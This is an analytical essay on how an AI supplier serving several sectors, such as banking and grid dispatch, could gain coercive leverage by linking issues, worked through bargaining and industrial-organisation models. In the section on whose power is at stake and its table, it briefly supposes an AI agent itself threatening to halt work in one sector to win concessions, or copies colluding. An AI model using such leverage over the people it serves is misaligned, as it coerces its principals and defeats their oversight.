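# Issue linkage across sectors as a source of coercive power for AI systems

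## What linkage, dependence and coercion mean

Issue linkage means making an outcome in one area conditional on a concession in another. Scholars of international relations have studied it mostly between states, as when a government withholds cooperation on defence to win a concession on trade. Whoever controls an AI system that serves several sectors, such as banking and electricity, could in principle use linkage in the same way. Few writers have addressed that case directly, so a theory of it has to draw on work about states and firms.

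Suppose a foreign company provides an AI system to a middle-sized country. The banks use it to clear payments, and the grid operator uses it for dispatch, the minute-by-minute choice of which power stations run and how much power each produces. The country's energy regulator requires a human engineer to approve any large change in dispatch. The company finds this safety rule expensive, so it tells the government that it will stop the payments service at the end of the month unless the rule is removed.

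The company here is the supplier, the party that can withdraw a service, and the government is the target, the party asked for a concession. The system is an integrated AI system because several sectors depend on it. The demand is a case of linkage because it concerns electricity while the threat concerns payments. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defines linkage between states in the same way, as one state making its course of action on an issue contingent on another's behaviour in a different issue area.

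Some made-up numbers help. Say the safety rule is worth 50 million to the country in accidents avoided, losing the dispatch service would cost it 30 million, and losing the payments service would cost it 80 million. A threat to stop dispatch fails, since the government would sooner lose 30 than 50. A threat to stop payments may succeed. These losses are the company's leverage: the loss one party can credibly impose on another by withdrawing or degrading what it supplies. The word "credibly" matters, because the company would lose its fees too. If the government puts the chance that the company will carry out the threat at *p*, and cares only about expected losses, it gives in when 80*p* is more than 50, that is, when *p* is above about 63 per cent. (It also has to believe that the company won't be back next month with another demand.)

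A party's disagreement point is what it is left with if bargaining fails. *Interactions*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton textbook on world politics, calls this the "reversion outcome" and traces bargaining power to it, because the party that can better live with failure has less reason to concede. A party can therefore gain power by making failure worse for the other side, which is coercion, or by making it better for itself. China made failure better for itself during its trade dispute with the United States by buying soybeans from Brazil instead of from American farmers. For the government in the example, the equivalent is a fallback, meaning staff, equipment or another supplier able to take over when the service stops.

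When two parties bargain over two issues, there are two disagreement points. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* presents a formal model of this case and derives a family of solutions in which the parties' relative gains are equal across issues and a party does better by improving its bargaining power over either one. On that logic, a country that built a good fallback for payments would also be protecting its grid rules.

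### Trades and threats

Linkage can benefit both sides. Suppose the company wants a ten-year payments contract, which is worth 10 million to it but would cost the government 4 million in lost flexibility. The government wants the company to keep a staffed control room for the grid inside the country, which is worth 9 million to the government but would cost the company 5 million. Neither would grant the other's request for nothing, but if they grant both, each gains a net 5 million.

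Tollison and Willett drew this distinction in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979). They observed that most well-publicised proposals for linkage looked like attempts by countries to extend dominant bargaining or veto power from one issue area into others. They added a second rationale from the economics of exchange, which is that linking issues lets states reach mutually beneficial agreements that neither issue would support alone. Only the extension of power is a concern here, but the same supplier can practise both kinds of linkage, and a ban on all linkage would forbid the control-room bargain as well as the threat.

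Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart in real cases. Between 1969 and 1972, the Nixon administration got Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, treats this as one state using linkage to force an asymmetric deal on another. But in Musgrave's own model, a failed negotiation leaves the status quo in place, and nobody ends up worse off than before. The linkage could therefore be described as either a threat to keep Okinawa or an offer to return it.

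Coercion, in the sense that matters for leverage, is getting a party to act by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Robert Nozick's influential 1969 analysis. Slightly simplified, P coerces Q when P aims to keep Q from doing something, tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and Q believes this and refrains, partly to avoid the consequence. An ordinary sale has much the same structure, so it takes a further test to separate threats from offers. The test compares the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, Q's situation in the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if that outcome is worse than the baseline, as when a robber's victim refuses to hand over her purse. A customer who declines to buy a holiday is no worse off than normal, so the seller has made an offer.

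If the company's contract has five years to run, stopping the payments service puts the country below its baseline, and the company is making a threat. The answer is less clear if the contract expires this month and the company will renew only once the rule is dropped, since neither side is obliged to renew. But if the banks have used the system for ten years and let go the people who used to do the work, the service is part of the normal course of events. Dependence has moved the baseline, so a refusal to sell that would have troubled nobody in the first year can amount to a threat in the tenth.

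Nozick's conditions also show how leverage can exist without coercion. The regulator might drop its rule because it can guess what the company would do, even though the company has said nothing. Or nobody may have noticed the leverage. If the banks and the grid operator each chose the system on its merits, without consulting each other, their separate deployments combine to create emergent leverage, which nobody designed. It becomes coercion only when somebody uses it to make a demand and the target gives way.

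### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The amount of a service that a target buys from a supplier is a poor measure of the supplier's leverage. Keohane and Nye explain why in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of *Power and Interdependence*, by splitting dependence into two parts. Sensitivity is how much an outside change hurts the target before it has altered its policies in response, and vulnerability is how much the change still hurts afterward.

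Keohane and Nye illustrate the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability with two countries that each import 35 per cent of the petroleum they need. A price rise looks equally bad for both, but one can shift to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't. Their sensitivity may be the same, but the second country is more vulnerable. Keohane and Nye also draw cost curves for three imaginary countries hit by the same shock. Country A is more sensitive than country B but much less vulnerable, because it suffers more at first, then changes its policy and brings its costs almost to nothing, while B's costs continue.

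A high import share, then, suggests only that sensitivity may be high. The United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, but Keohane and Nye deny that this figure shows American vulnerability to the exporters. One would first have to know how much time and money it would take to switch to substitutes. Sellers can also be highly sensitive without being as vulnerable as their buyers. Between 1972 and 1975, Soviet purchases drove up American grain prices sharply, so the United States was highly sensitive to the trade. But it had the bargaining advantage because it could store its grain or give more of it away as food aid, whereas the main Soviet alternative was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat.

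In *Interdependence and power*, Baldwin criticizes this terminology. He notes that Kenneth Waltz had already drawn the distinction in 1970, and that vulnerability is close to what writers on trade had long called dependence, meaning the cost of going without the relationship. Albert Hirschman's 1945 study of trade and national power had described a country's gain from trade as the part of its well-being that its trading partners can take away. Baldwin is probably right about the history, but the two terms are still useful for AI services because the effects of a cut-off could be very different in the first week than in the second year.

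In the payments example, the country's loss of 80 million might consist of 70 million in the first three months, while the banks move to another processor, and 10 million in lasting extra costs for the replacement. With a month's notice or less, the company can threaten most of the 80 million. With a year's notice, the banks would move before the cut-off and the country would lose only the 10 million. No government would give up a safety rule worth 50 million to avoid that loss. The country's market share figures are the same in both cases. Keohane and Nye rank vulnerability above sensitivity as a source of power, but they allow that sensitivity can give real influence when changing policy quickly would be prohibitively costly. A service that banks use every minute and need months to replace seems to fit that exception.

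A chokepoint is a point in a network whose controller can deny others access. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the power of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain depends on switching costs, inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as market share. It also argues that such power will probably weaken as buyers stockpile and governments pay for substitutes.

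### Which system, and whose power

"One AI system" can mean at least three things. It can mean one agent working in both the banks and the grid, where an agent is a program that pursues tasks over time with a single memory and plan. It can mean one model running in many copies, where the banks' copy and the grid's copy share trained weights but there is no contact between them. Or it can mean one provider's set of models, which may have little in common beyond the company that sells them.

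It can be hard to tell whether many copies of an AI system are one agent or several. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and asks whether the result is one agent or eighteen. It argues that the law should count agents by their goals. The law has to treat identical twins as two agents if one cares nothing for the other, because punishing the wrong twin would deter nobody. If both are content so long as either gets her way, it has to treat them as one. The paper does not discuss bargaining, but under the same test, the copies in the banks and the copies in the grid form a single party only if a concession won in one place counts as a gain in the other.

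Copies of an AI model can fail together even if they have no common goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread through all of them. Such a failure would be an accident rather than coercion, because nobody is making a demand, but it gives some idea of the damage that a party in control of the model could threaten.

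That party could be the company, as in the example, or one of two others. The first is a state with authority over the company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and that for almost every other country, continued service depends on both the commercial decisions of foreign firms and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments. If a government forbids a company to sell when the company wants to, the target gains nothing by making concessions to the company. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, notes that a state exercises this kind of power through an export licence rather than a price.

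The other candidate is the AI system itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already act as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises, citing systems that screen job applicants, decide loans and execute trades. These systems affect people's lives, but that alone does not give them leverage. A system that screens applicants has leverage only if it can stop screening, or do it badly, against its operator's wishes, and it can coerce only if it would demand something in return.

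Keohane and Nye apply their framework to oil firms bargaining with host governments, so it already covers companies. Extending it to an AI system as a party is an inference. Pairing each of the three forms with each of the three holders gives nine situations.

| | The system holds the power | The company holds the power | A state holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | The agent threatens to stop work in one sector to gain something in another. | The company has the agent make or carry out the threat. The agent might refuse. | A state orders the company to redirect or stop the agent. |
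| **One model, many copies** | Copies have to act together, through shared goals or messages. | The company withdraws or alters the model, and every sector feels it at once. | A ban on exporting one model reaches every sector that uses it. |
| **One provider, several models** | Different models have to collude. | The company ties its contracts together. The threat needs no special ability in the AI. | An order to stop serving a country cuts off every model the company sells there. |

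AI agents, the companies that supply them and the governments those companies answer to pose different risks because each calls for different precautions. A second model from the same company helps if the first one fails or misbehaves, but not if the company is making the threat. Using a second company addresses that threat, unless both companies answer to the same government. A country that runs all its systems domestically, through a firm it controls, has addressed the risks from foreign states and companies, but may still face a risk from the agent itself.

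It remains to be established whether spanning sectors adds to the leverage an AI supplier already holds in each one. Keohane and Nye doubted that strong states could link unrelated issues at will. Two countries might depend on AI equally in each sector, so that in both, losing payments costs 80 million and losing dispatch costs 30 million, for a total of 110 million. Two unrelated companies supply the services in the first country, and a single company supplies both in the second. A company that only clears payments has no reason to care about a dispatch rule, while the single company wants a concession on that rule and can use its control of payments to press for it. The companies differ in motive, but the dispatch company could in theory close that gap by paying the payments company to make its threat. For integration to add leverage beyond this, it must either make the loss larger than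 110 million or let the supplier extract more from the same loss.

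## How one supplier pools threats from several sectors

A supplier can gain more by threatening the same loss if it can use its hold over one sector to win a concession in another. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how a powerful state does this. One of its examples is American pressure to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China. The United States can threaten ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines, or the Dutch government, which can forbid ASML to export them. The demand is the same either way, but ASML will weigh only its own losses, while the government has to consider the losses of every Dutch firm that depends on American goods.

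In the model, the powerful state sells an input to a small country with two sectors. Sector 1 can't produce anything without the input. Sector 2 uses both the input and an alternative from another seller. The powerful state wants Sector 2 to abandon the alternative, perhaps because a geopolitical rival makes it. The state can demand money or reduced use of the alternative, and it stops selling the input to anyone who refuses.

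The paper is about states, so applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose a company supplies an AI system to a country's banks (sector 1) and power companies (sector 2). The power companies also use a rival's AI system for part of their work, and the company wants them to stop using it. The company's system is worth 10 million to the banks and 2 million to the power companies. The rival's system is worth 8 million to the power companies, and getting them to abandon it completely is worth 20 million to the company.

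### Threatening the sectors separately or together

A target gives in only if that leaves it no worse off than refusing, a condition that economists call a participation constraint. Banks that refuse end up with nothing, so they will make any payment *T*₁ that satisfies

10 − *T*₁ ≥ 0.

Power companies that refuse lose the company's system but keep the whole of the rival's, worth 8. If they accept, they keep the company's system and a share *k* of the rival's, and make a payment *T*₂. They accept if

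2 + 8*k* − *T*₂ ≥ 8.

The company takes 10 from the banks. It asks the power companies for no money, because each million of cost it imposes on them can bring it either 1 million in cash or 2.5 million in damage to its rival (20 divided by 8). With *T*₂ at zero, the lowest possible *k* is 0.75. The power companies therefore give up a quarter of the rival's system, which is worth 5 to the company and brings the company's total gain to 15. Proposition 1 in the paper states the general result that the supplier drives out the alternative as far as its leverage over sector 2 allows, and demands money from that sector only if it has leverage left over.

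Now suppose that the company threatens the government with the loss of both services at once. The government adds up the gains and losses of the two sectors, so there is a single constraint:

10 + 2 + 8*k* − *T* ≥ 8.

Even if the power companies abandon the rival's system completely, the country still gets 12 from the company's system, compared with 8 if it refuses. The company can therefore demand complete abandonment and a payment of 4, for a gain of 24. In Proposition 2, which covers this case, only the sum of the supplier's leverage over the two sectors matters.

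The country loses 12 million in both cases. When the company presses the sectors separately, the banks lose 10 million and the power companies lose 2 million. When it presses the government, the country pays 4 million and loses 8 million from reduced use of the rival's system. Because the company takes only 4 million from the banks instead of 10 million, they keep a benefit of 6 million that a cut-off would destroy. This 6 million is slack, or leverage that the company's demands on the banks have not used, and the government will accept a cost of up to 6 million elsewhere to protect it. Clayton and colleagues call this slack sharing. The company gains 1 for every 1 the banks pay, but 2.5 for every 1 the country loses from reduced use of the rival's system, so moving 6 million of leverage from the first use to the second raises its gain by 9 million, from 15 million to 24 million.

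Slack sharing gains the company nothing in some cases. If its system were worth 8 to the power companies instead of 2, the company could get the rival's system abandoned by pressing them alone. If its system were worth nothing to the banks, it would have no slack to move. If abandonment were worth only 8 to the company, it would do at least as well by taking the cash. Proposition 3 generalizes these comparisons. Threatening the government becomes more attractive to the supplier as its hold over sector 1 grows, its hold over sector 2 shrinks, and its dislike of the alternative increases.

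In the model, the government completely controls its firms, which few governments do. In the example, a deal with the government leaves the banks 6 better off than separate threats would, and the power companies 6 worse off, so the power companies have reason to fight it in court or in parliament. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge such limits and conjecture that a government with blunt tools is a less useful target. They also assume that the government does nothing when the supplier presses firms directly. A real government might forbid its firms to comply, or pay for a fallback in advance.

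A more important assumption for understanding linkage is that money in the model can flow only from the target to the supplier. Otherwise, the company could take 10 from the banks, pay the power companies 6 to drop the rival's system altogether, and again end up with 24 without threatening the government. Linkage is valuable here because it gets the company something it can't buy. Such a restriction is plausible, since a company can't lawfully pay an energy regulator to drop a safety rule but may be free to let a contract with the banks lapse.

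### Playing small firms off against each other

So far we have assumed that the rival's system is equally useful no matter how many firms use it. Clayton and colleagues are more interested in technologies that improve as more firms adopt them. Their example is the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. With such a technology, the supplier may do better by threatening firms one by one.

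Suppose the rival's system is worth 8 to the power companies when all of them use it fully, but only 2 once the sector as a whole starts to cut back, because fewer engineers learn it and fewer tools work with it. The supplier tells each firm to drop the rival's system. There are many firms, and none is large enough to affect what that system is worth. A firm that expects the others to comply compares the supplier's system, worth 2, with the rival's, now also worth 2 (both figures are sector totals), and has nothing to gain by refusing. If all the firms comply, the sector loses something that was worth 8, although each firm thought it was giving up its share of 2.

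The company now gains 30 from separate threats, 10 from the banks and 20 from the power companies abandoning its rival. It would get only 24 from the government, because the government knows that if it refuses, all the power companies will stay with the rival and the system will keep its full value. The country loses 18 instead of 12. If the diminished value is *m* (and at least 2), the firms give up a share 2/*m* of the rival's system, so the company gains 10 + 40/*m*. That exceeds 24 when *m* is below about 2.9. The remaining part of Proposition 3 follows, which is that the supplier prefers to threaten firms more often when economies of scale are stronger.

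The result depends on what the firms expect of one another. If every power company expected the others to refuse, refusing would be worth 8 and complying only 2, and the threat would fail. The model simply assumes the outcome in which they comply.

If an association negotiated for all the power companies but not for the banks, the power companies couldn't be played off against each other, and the banks' slack wouldn't be exposed. With *m* at 2, the association would never agree to cut back on the rival's system, because what remained would be worth too little. The company could get at most 2 in cash from the association, and its total gain would fall to 12. The paper doesn't consider such an association, but it suggests reading the firms as separate European countries and the government as the European Union. On that reading, countries that negotiate as a bloc can't be turned against each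 other, but the supplier can use its hold over one member to extract a concession from another.

### One supplier or two

Clayton and colleagues compare a united target with a divided one, and their supplier is always a single state. An AI system that spans sectors raises a comparison between one supplier and several. The second row of this table extends the worked example to two companies, one serving the banks and the other serving the power companies. That row is an inference from the model, with economies of scale set back to zero and no payments to the targets.

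| | Banks and power companies answer for themselves | The government answers for both |
|---|---|---|
| **One supplier** | Gain of 15. Its hold over the banks is no use against the power companies. | Gain of 24. It takes less from the banks and gets its rival driven out. |
| **Two suppliers** | Combined gain of 15: one takes 10 in cash, the other gets a concession worth 5. | Combined gain of 15 if each acts alone, and 24 if they agree to make their threats together. |

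Having one company supply both services adds nothing when the targets are separate. It adds 9 when a government answers for both sectors, but only if two companies would have failed to reach an agreement. In such an agreement, the banks' supplier takes 4 from the government instead of 10 and makes its service conditional on the rival's system being abandoned. In return, the power companies' supplier pays it at least 6 to make up for the lost cash. The power companies' supplier can afford up to 15, because it gets 20 with the deal and would have had 5 without it. Any price between 6 and 15 leaves both companies better off.

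Making it work would be harder. Competition authorities would probably take an interest, and a court is unlikely to enforce a contract to threaten a third party. The banks' supplier would also be risking its own fees in someone else's dispute, which could make the government doubt its threat. Economic theory doesn't settle how often such deals would succeed. Economists call it common agency when several parties try to influence one. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) leaves aside the variety closest to this one, in which the parties have no recognised right to set incentives and must bargain for influence. The paper's example is campaign donors trying to sway a politician.

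A government with authority over both companies can overcome these difficulties by giving an order. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a hegemon as a country that can coordinate the threats of firms that would otherwise each act in their own interest. In the paper's model, a buyer can take delivery and then refuse to pay. Suppose a buyer could gain 6 by not paying supplier J, whose future deliveries are worth 4 to it, and 1 by not paying supplier K, whose future deliveries are worth 10. J won't deliver, because it knows the buyer wouldn't pay. If J and K both agree to cut off a buyer who fails to pay either of them, the buyer would gain 7 by paying neither but lose future deliveries worth 14. It therefore pays both, and J can safely deliver.

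The joint threat has made the buyer better off, since it can now trade with J. The hegemon's leverage is the most the buyer would give up, in money, changed purchases or political concessions, to keep that benefit. By the test that separates threats from offers, this looks more like an offer, although an extension to the model also lets the hegemon threaten to cut off anyone who turns it down. Clayton and colleagues prove that the hegemon never does worse by joining every threat it can. Two AI companies that compete for customers and share no technology could still act as one supplier if the same government directs them, and the power would then belong to that government.

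Conversely, one company may behave like two. Neubauer (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Collusion and the Internal Structure of Firms*, notes that large firms often give each market to a manager who maximises only that division's profits. Slack can move between markets only if somebody coordinates them. In the worked example, a head of banking whose bonus depends on banking revenue has no reason to accept 4 instead of 10 to help the energy division remove a competitor. Sharing profits and information between divisions can restore the link. An AI company's leverage therefore depends partly on its internal organisation, which outsiders may find hard to observe.

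### When contact in several markets adds nothing

The idea of sharing slack comes from research on competitors that meet in more than one market. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when such contact helps firms keep prices high. If two firms split a monopoly profit equally, either could undercut the other and take the whole profit for one period, but a price war would then leave both with no profit. If each firm values next period's profit at δ times this period's, sharing is at least as profitable as undercutting when δ is at least 0.5.

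Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, illustrates linking by adding a market where δ² replaces δ, as it would if the firms met there half as often. Collusion in that market alone requires a δ of at least 0.707. But if undercutting in either market starts a price war in both, the two conditions merge into δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. Between 0.618 and 0.707, the firms can keep prices high in the harder market only by linking it to the easier one. If the second market is a copy of the first, the merged condition is δ + δ ≥ 1, which brings the threshold back to 0.5. This is Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result, that contact in several markets adds nothing for identical firms in identical markets.

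The same thing happens to an AI supplier facing two identical sectors. Suppose the company's system is worth 6 to the banks and 6 to the power companies, so that its total leverage is still 12, and both sectors use a rival's system that is worth 8 to them and whose abandonment is worth 20 to the company. Pressed separately, each sector gives up three quarters of the rival's system, for a total gain of 30. A government answering for both would give up the same amount in total, and the company would again gain 30. Serving more sectors, then, does not by itself increase leverage through slack sharing. The company needs more leverage than it can profitably use in one place and too little in another. (*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds an exception among colluding firms: contact always helps if each extra loss hurts more than the one before. The equivalent for a country is a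 joint loss larger than the sum of its parts.)

The evidence on how often real markets differ in the right way is mixed. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* links more contact between airlines to higher fares. In *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two firms lead both markets. They estimated how much linking the markets could raise prices, whether or not the firms had actually linked them, and found that the effect would be small. In their model, linking matters much only if each firm is the one with slack in a different market, and they suspect that this condition was not met. Because these studies cover rivals colluding against consumers, they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be between an AI supplier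 and a government, but they suggest that counting shared markets is a poor way to estimate it.

Linking can also backfire when the parties can't see clearly what the others are doing. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one in four chance of a slump, and firms can't tell a slump from undercutting. The probability that cooperation breaks down in both markets is 1 in 16 if firms treat them separately, but 7 in 16 if a slump in either market ends cooperation in both. An AI company that threatened to withdraw from banking whenever it suspected cheating in the power sector would run a similar risk, since one false alarm would cost it the fees from both. The proof that a hegemon can't lose by joining its threats assumes full information, so it doesn't cover this case.

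### Leverage that the price has already used up

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, objects that an imbalance in dependence is not enough to give a less dependent state political influence over a more dependent one. Suppose a supplier and a government bargain over the fee for a payments service. If the government needs the deal more, the fee will already be high. If the supplier then wants a concession on the grid, it has to offer a lower fee in return. Trade therefore gives the supplier influence only if exchanging a lower fee for the concession leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the fee alone. According to Wagner, whether such an exchange exists is unrelated to how unequal the dependence is.

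The only assumption the argument needs from bargaining theory is that the parties don't leave mutual gains unused. It implies that a large state whose tariffs already extract as much as possible from its trade cannot also use that trade to gain political influence. In his 1945 study, Hirschman accepted that Nazi Germany could buy influence in Eastern Europe by paying above world prices, but he denied that it needed to. If Wagner is right, Germany did need to make some such economic concession.

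Slack sharing is consistent with this argument. A company that has taken 10 from the banks has no leverage left over them, and it can get the rest of the rival's system abandoned only by giving up 6 of that money. The swap is possible because abandonment is worth 20 to the company and costs the power companies 8. The dispatch rule in the earlier example was worth 50 million to the government. If scrapping it would save the company only 30 million, the company would do better to use its hold over payments to demand higher fees. Linkage is the better use of its leverage only if the rule costs the company more than 50 million, or if it can't ask for the money.

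The claim that the supplier has already used its leverage to set the price is weaker. It fails when a regulator caps the fee or when the price is out of date, since banks may still be paying a fee they agreed to before they came to depend on the service. It can also fail when the buyer's losses are smaller than the country's. Wagner warns against equating market power with bargaining power, and notes that when governments ration a scarce good such as oil, a foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than market power. Payments could be similar. The amount a bank will pay for the service doesn't reflect the losses of shops that can't sell anything while it is down, so a company that charges every bank the most it will pay may still have leverage over the government.

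Linkage might also change how the parties divide a gain without creating a new gain. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* offers a solution that does this. Two parties bargain over two issues, each worth 1. Let *D*₁ be the total that party 1 would have if talks failed on both issues, and *D*₂ the same for party 2. The standard Nash solution, which here splits the gains over the disagreement points equally, gives party 1 (2 + *D*₁ − *D*₂)/2, whether or not the issues are linked. The linked solution gives party 1 2*D*₁/(*D*₁ + *D*₂).

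Suppose that without a deal the supplier would have 0.4 on payments and 0.1 on the grid, while the government would have 0.1 and 0.2. The supplier gets 1.1 of the available 2 under Nash's solution and 1.25 under the linked one. On the grid, where it has the weaker position, its share rises from 0.45 to about 0.54, so its strength in payments carries over. But the linked solution rests on two properties presented as desirable. One is that if a party's strength relative to the other party is the same on both issues, the division should reflect that strength. The other is that moving bargaining power from one issue to the other should leave each party's total unchanged. Neither property gives the government a reason to accept 0.75 when separate talks would bring it 0.9, so it should insist on separate talks if it can.

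Antitrust economists associated with the University of Chicago made a similar objection about firms, known as the single monopoly profit argument. Say a customer would pay up to 100 for a payments system that only one company sells. The customer also needs accounting software, which many firms sell at cost for 20. The company can charge 100 for the payments system alone. If it sells the system only with its own accounting software, the customer will pay at most 120 for the pair, because the software is available elsewhere for 20. The company spends 20 to make the software, so it is left with 100, the same as before. If its software is worse than its competitors', it earns less by tying the two products than by selling the payments system alone.

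The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the company can charge the full 100 for payments. If a regulator caps that price at 60, the company can sell its accounting software for 60 as well and recover the missing 40. The argument also assumes that the software market stays competitive. If software firms need many customers to cover their costs, tying may drive them out and let the company raise its prices later. This works much like the spillover between users that let the AI company get the power companies to act against their own interests.

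The argument also assumes that one customer buys both products and that many firms sell the second at cost. Banks won't pay more for their own service because of what the power companies do, so a company that wants to link the two needs to bargain with a government that can act for both sectors. If the company wants a safety rule ended, no competitor can supply that for 20. The government must either concede or accept the cut-off, so the most the company can demand depends on how much harm the cut-off would do.

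## When losing two sectors together costs more than losing each alone

The examples so far have assumed that a country's losses add up, so that a country that loses 80 million without payments and 30 million without dispatch loses 110 million without both. The true joint loss, meaning the target's loss when service to several sectors stops at once, may be larger or smaller than that sum. If it is larger, a company that serves both sectors can threaten harm that two companies serving one sector each, and acting alone, could not.

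Dafny, Ho and Lee (2016), in *The Price Effects of Cross-Market Hospital Mergers*, work out the condition for American hospitals. Private insurers negotiate a price with each hospital, then sell employers a health plan that covers a network of hospitals. If two hospitals in different towns merge, they can refuse to join the network unless the insurer takes both. Let *L*₁ be the profit the insurer loses if only hospital 1 leaves the network, *L*₂ the profit it loses if only hospital 2 leaves, and *L*₁₂ the profit it loses if both leave. The merger gives the hospitals more leverage if

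*L*₁₂ > *L*₁ + *L*₂.

In the model, the insurer and a hospital split the gain from a deal equally. Leaving aside the hospitals' other income and costs, two separate hospitals get *L*₁/2 and *L*₂/2, because each negotiates assuming the insurer will reach a deal with the other. If they merge, they get *L*₁₂/2 together.

The condition holds if the insurer's profit is submodular, which means that each hospital adds less profit the more hospitals the network already has. Suppose hospital 2 leaves, and then hospital 1. The first departure costs the insurer *L*₂. The second costs it more than *L*₁, because hospital 1 adds more profit once hospital 2 has gone. The total loss is therefore greater than *L*₁ + *L*₂.

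A merger adds nothing if the insurer's profits are separable, meaning that its profit in one town doesn't depend on what happens in the other. Losing hospital 1 then costs *L*₁ whether or not the insurer also loses hospital 2, and the joint loss is the sum of the two separate losses. The country that loses 110 million is in the same position, so a company that supplies AI to both its banks and its grid can do it no more harm than two companies, each supplying one sector, could do in total. The company may still gain by sharing slack between the sectors.

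### Two sectors with one fallback

Suppose a country has one team of emergency engineers who can run either the payments system or grid dispatch without AI, but not both. If one service stops, the team takes over, and the country loses 3 million in overtime and delays. If both stop, the team covers one at a cost of 3 million and the failure of the other costs 17 million, for a joint loss of 20 million.

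If two companies supply the services, each can demand at most 3 million, or 6 million between them, whereas a single company supplying both can demand up to 20 million. The banks and the grid use the same amount of AI in both cases, and each sector on its own looks well protected. Suppose the country values a safety rule at 15 million. Neither of the two companies could get the rule dropped by threatening to leave, but the single company could, provided the government thought the company was more than 75 per cent likely to carry out the threat.

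These figures assume that each separate company makes its threat while the other's service is running. If the payments service has already stopped, because of a fault or a dispute, the emergency team is busy and the dispatch company's leverage rises from 3 million to 17 million. A company could wait for such a moment. The two companies could also threaten the full 20 million if they agreed to act together, and so could a government with authority over both.

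A different bargaining rule reduces a single supplier's advantage but doesn't remove it. The Shapley value gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join a deal. With two separate suppliers, a supplier adds nothing if it joins before the government, 17 million if it joins after the government but before the other supplier, and 3 million if it joins last. Over the six possible orders, this averages about 3.8 million for each supplier, or about 7.7 million for both, while a single supplier gets 10 million. Under the equal splits in the hospital model, the two separate suppliers would get only 3 million in total.

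### When either sector can stop everything

Now suppose a country has no emergency team, and its shops need both electricity and card payments to trade. Losing either service, or both, stops trade and costs 20 million. The joint loss is only half of *L*₁ + *L*₂, so the condition fails.

With equal splits, two separate suppliers get 10 million each, while a single supplier gets 10 million in total. The separate suppliers do better because each bargains as if the other's deal were settled, so each claims half of the same 20 million, leaving the government with nothing. Dafny and colleagues warn that this bargaining rule may be unsuitable when the suppliers' services depend strongly on each other, but separate suppliers also do better under the Shapley value, which gives them about 13.3 million between them, compared with 10 million for a single supplier.

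The result depends on the government having some bargaining power. If suppliers can make take-it-or-leave-it demands, a single supplier can take the whole 20 million, and two suppliers can't take more than that between them. But two suppliers may well ask for more. If each demands 15 million, the government would have to pay 30 million to avoid a loss of 20 million, so it refuses and trade stops. In that case, splitting the services between two companies leaves the same amount at stake and makes it more likely that trade stops.

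*Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) contains an early version of this result. It studies two competing firms that buy their inputs from suppliers at negotiated prices. According to *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (Ide, 2024), it found that a merger of the suppliers strengthens their bargaining position when the final products are substitutes and weakens it when the products are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. Shops' electricity and payments are complements in this sense. The two services that shared an emergency team behaved like substitutes, because when either one was running, the team was free to replace the other.

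Whether suppliers prefer to merge also depends on the form of the contract. Milliou and Petrakis (2005), in *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts*, show that suppliers to competing firms may prefer to stay separate if they negotiate a fixed fee as well as a price per unit. In Horn and Wolinsky's model, suppliers negotiate only a price per unit.

The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot made an older argument about complements in 1838, when he considered separate monopolists selling copper and zinc to makers of brass. Suppose the two metals cost nothing to produce, and buyers want 12 − *P* units of brass when the metals for one unit cost *P* in total. A single seller of both metals earns *P*(12 − *P*), so it charges 6 and earns 36. Separate sellers each charge 4, which is the most profitable price when the other charges 4. Buyers then pay 8 instead of 6 and buy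 less, and the sellers earn only 32 between them. They earn less because each seller ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its own price.

Cournot's sellers therefore charge their customers more in total than a single seller would, and gain less from it. But the total price depends on how they sell. In the model in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* (Spulber, 2016), separate sellers first offer schedules of how much they will supply at each price, then bargain with each buyer, and their prices add up to less than a single seller would charge for the bundle. For AI services, it seems safest to conclude that one supplier is not necessarily more dangerous than two when either service is essential, and that the comparison depends on how the suppliers make their demands.

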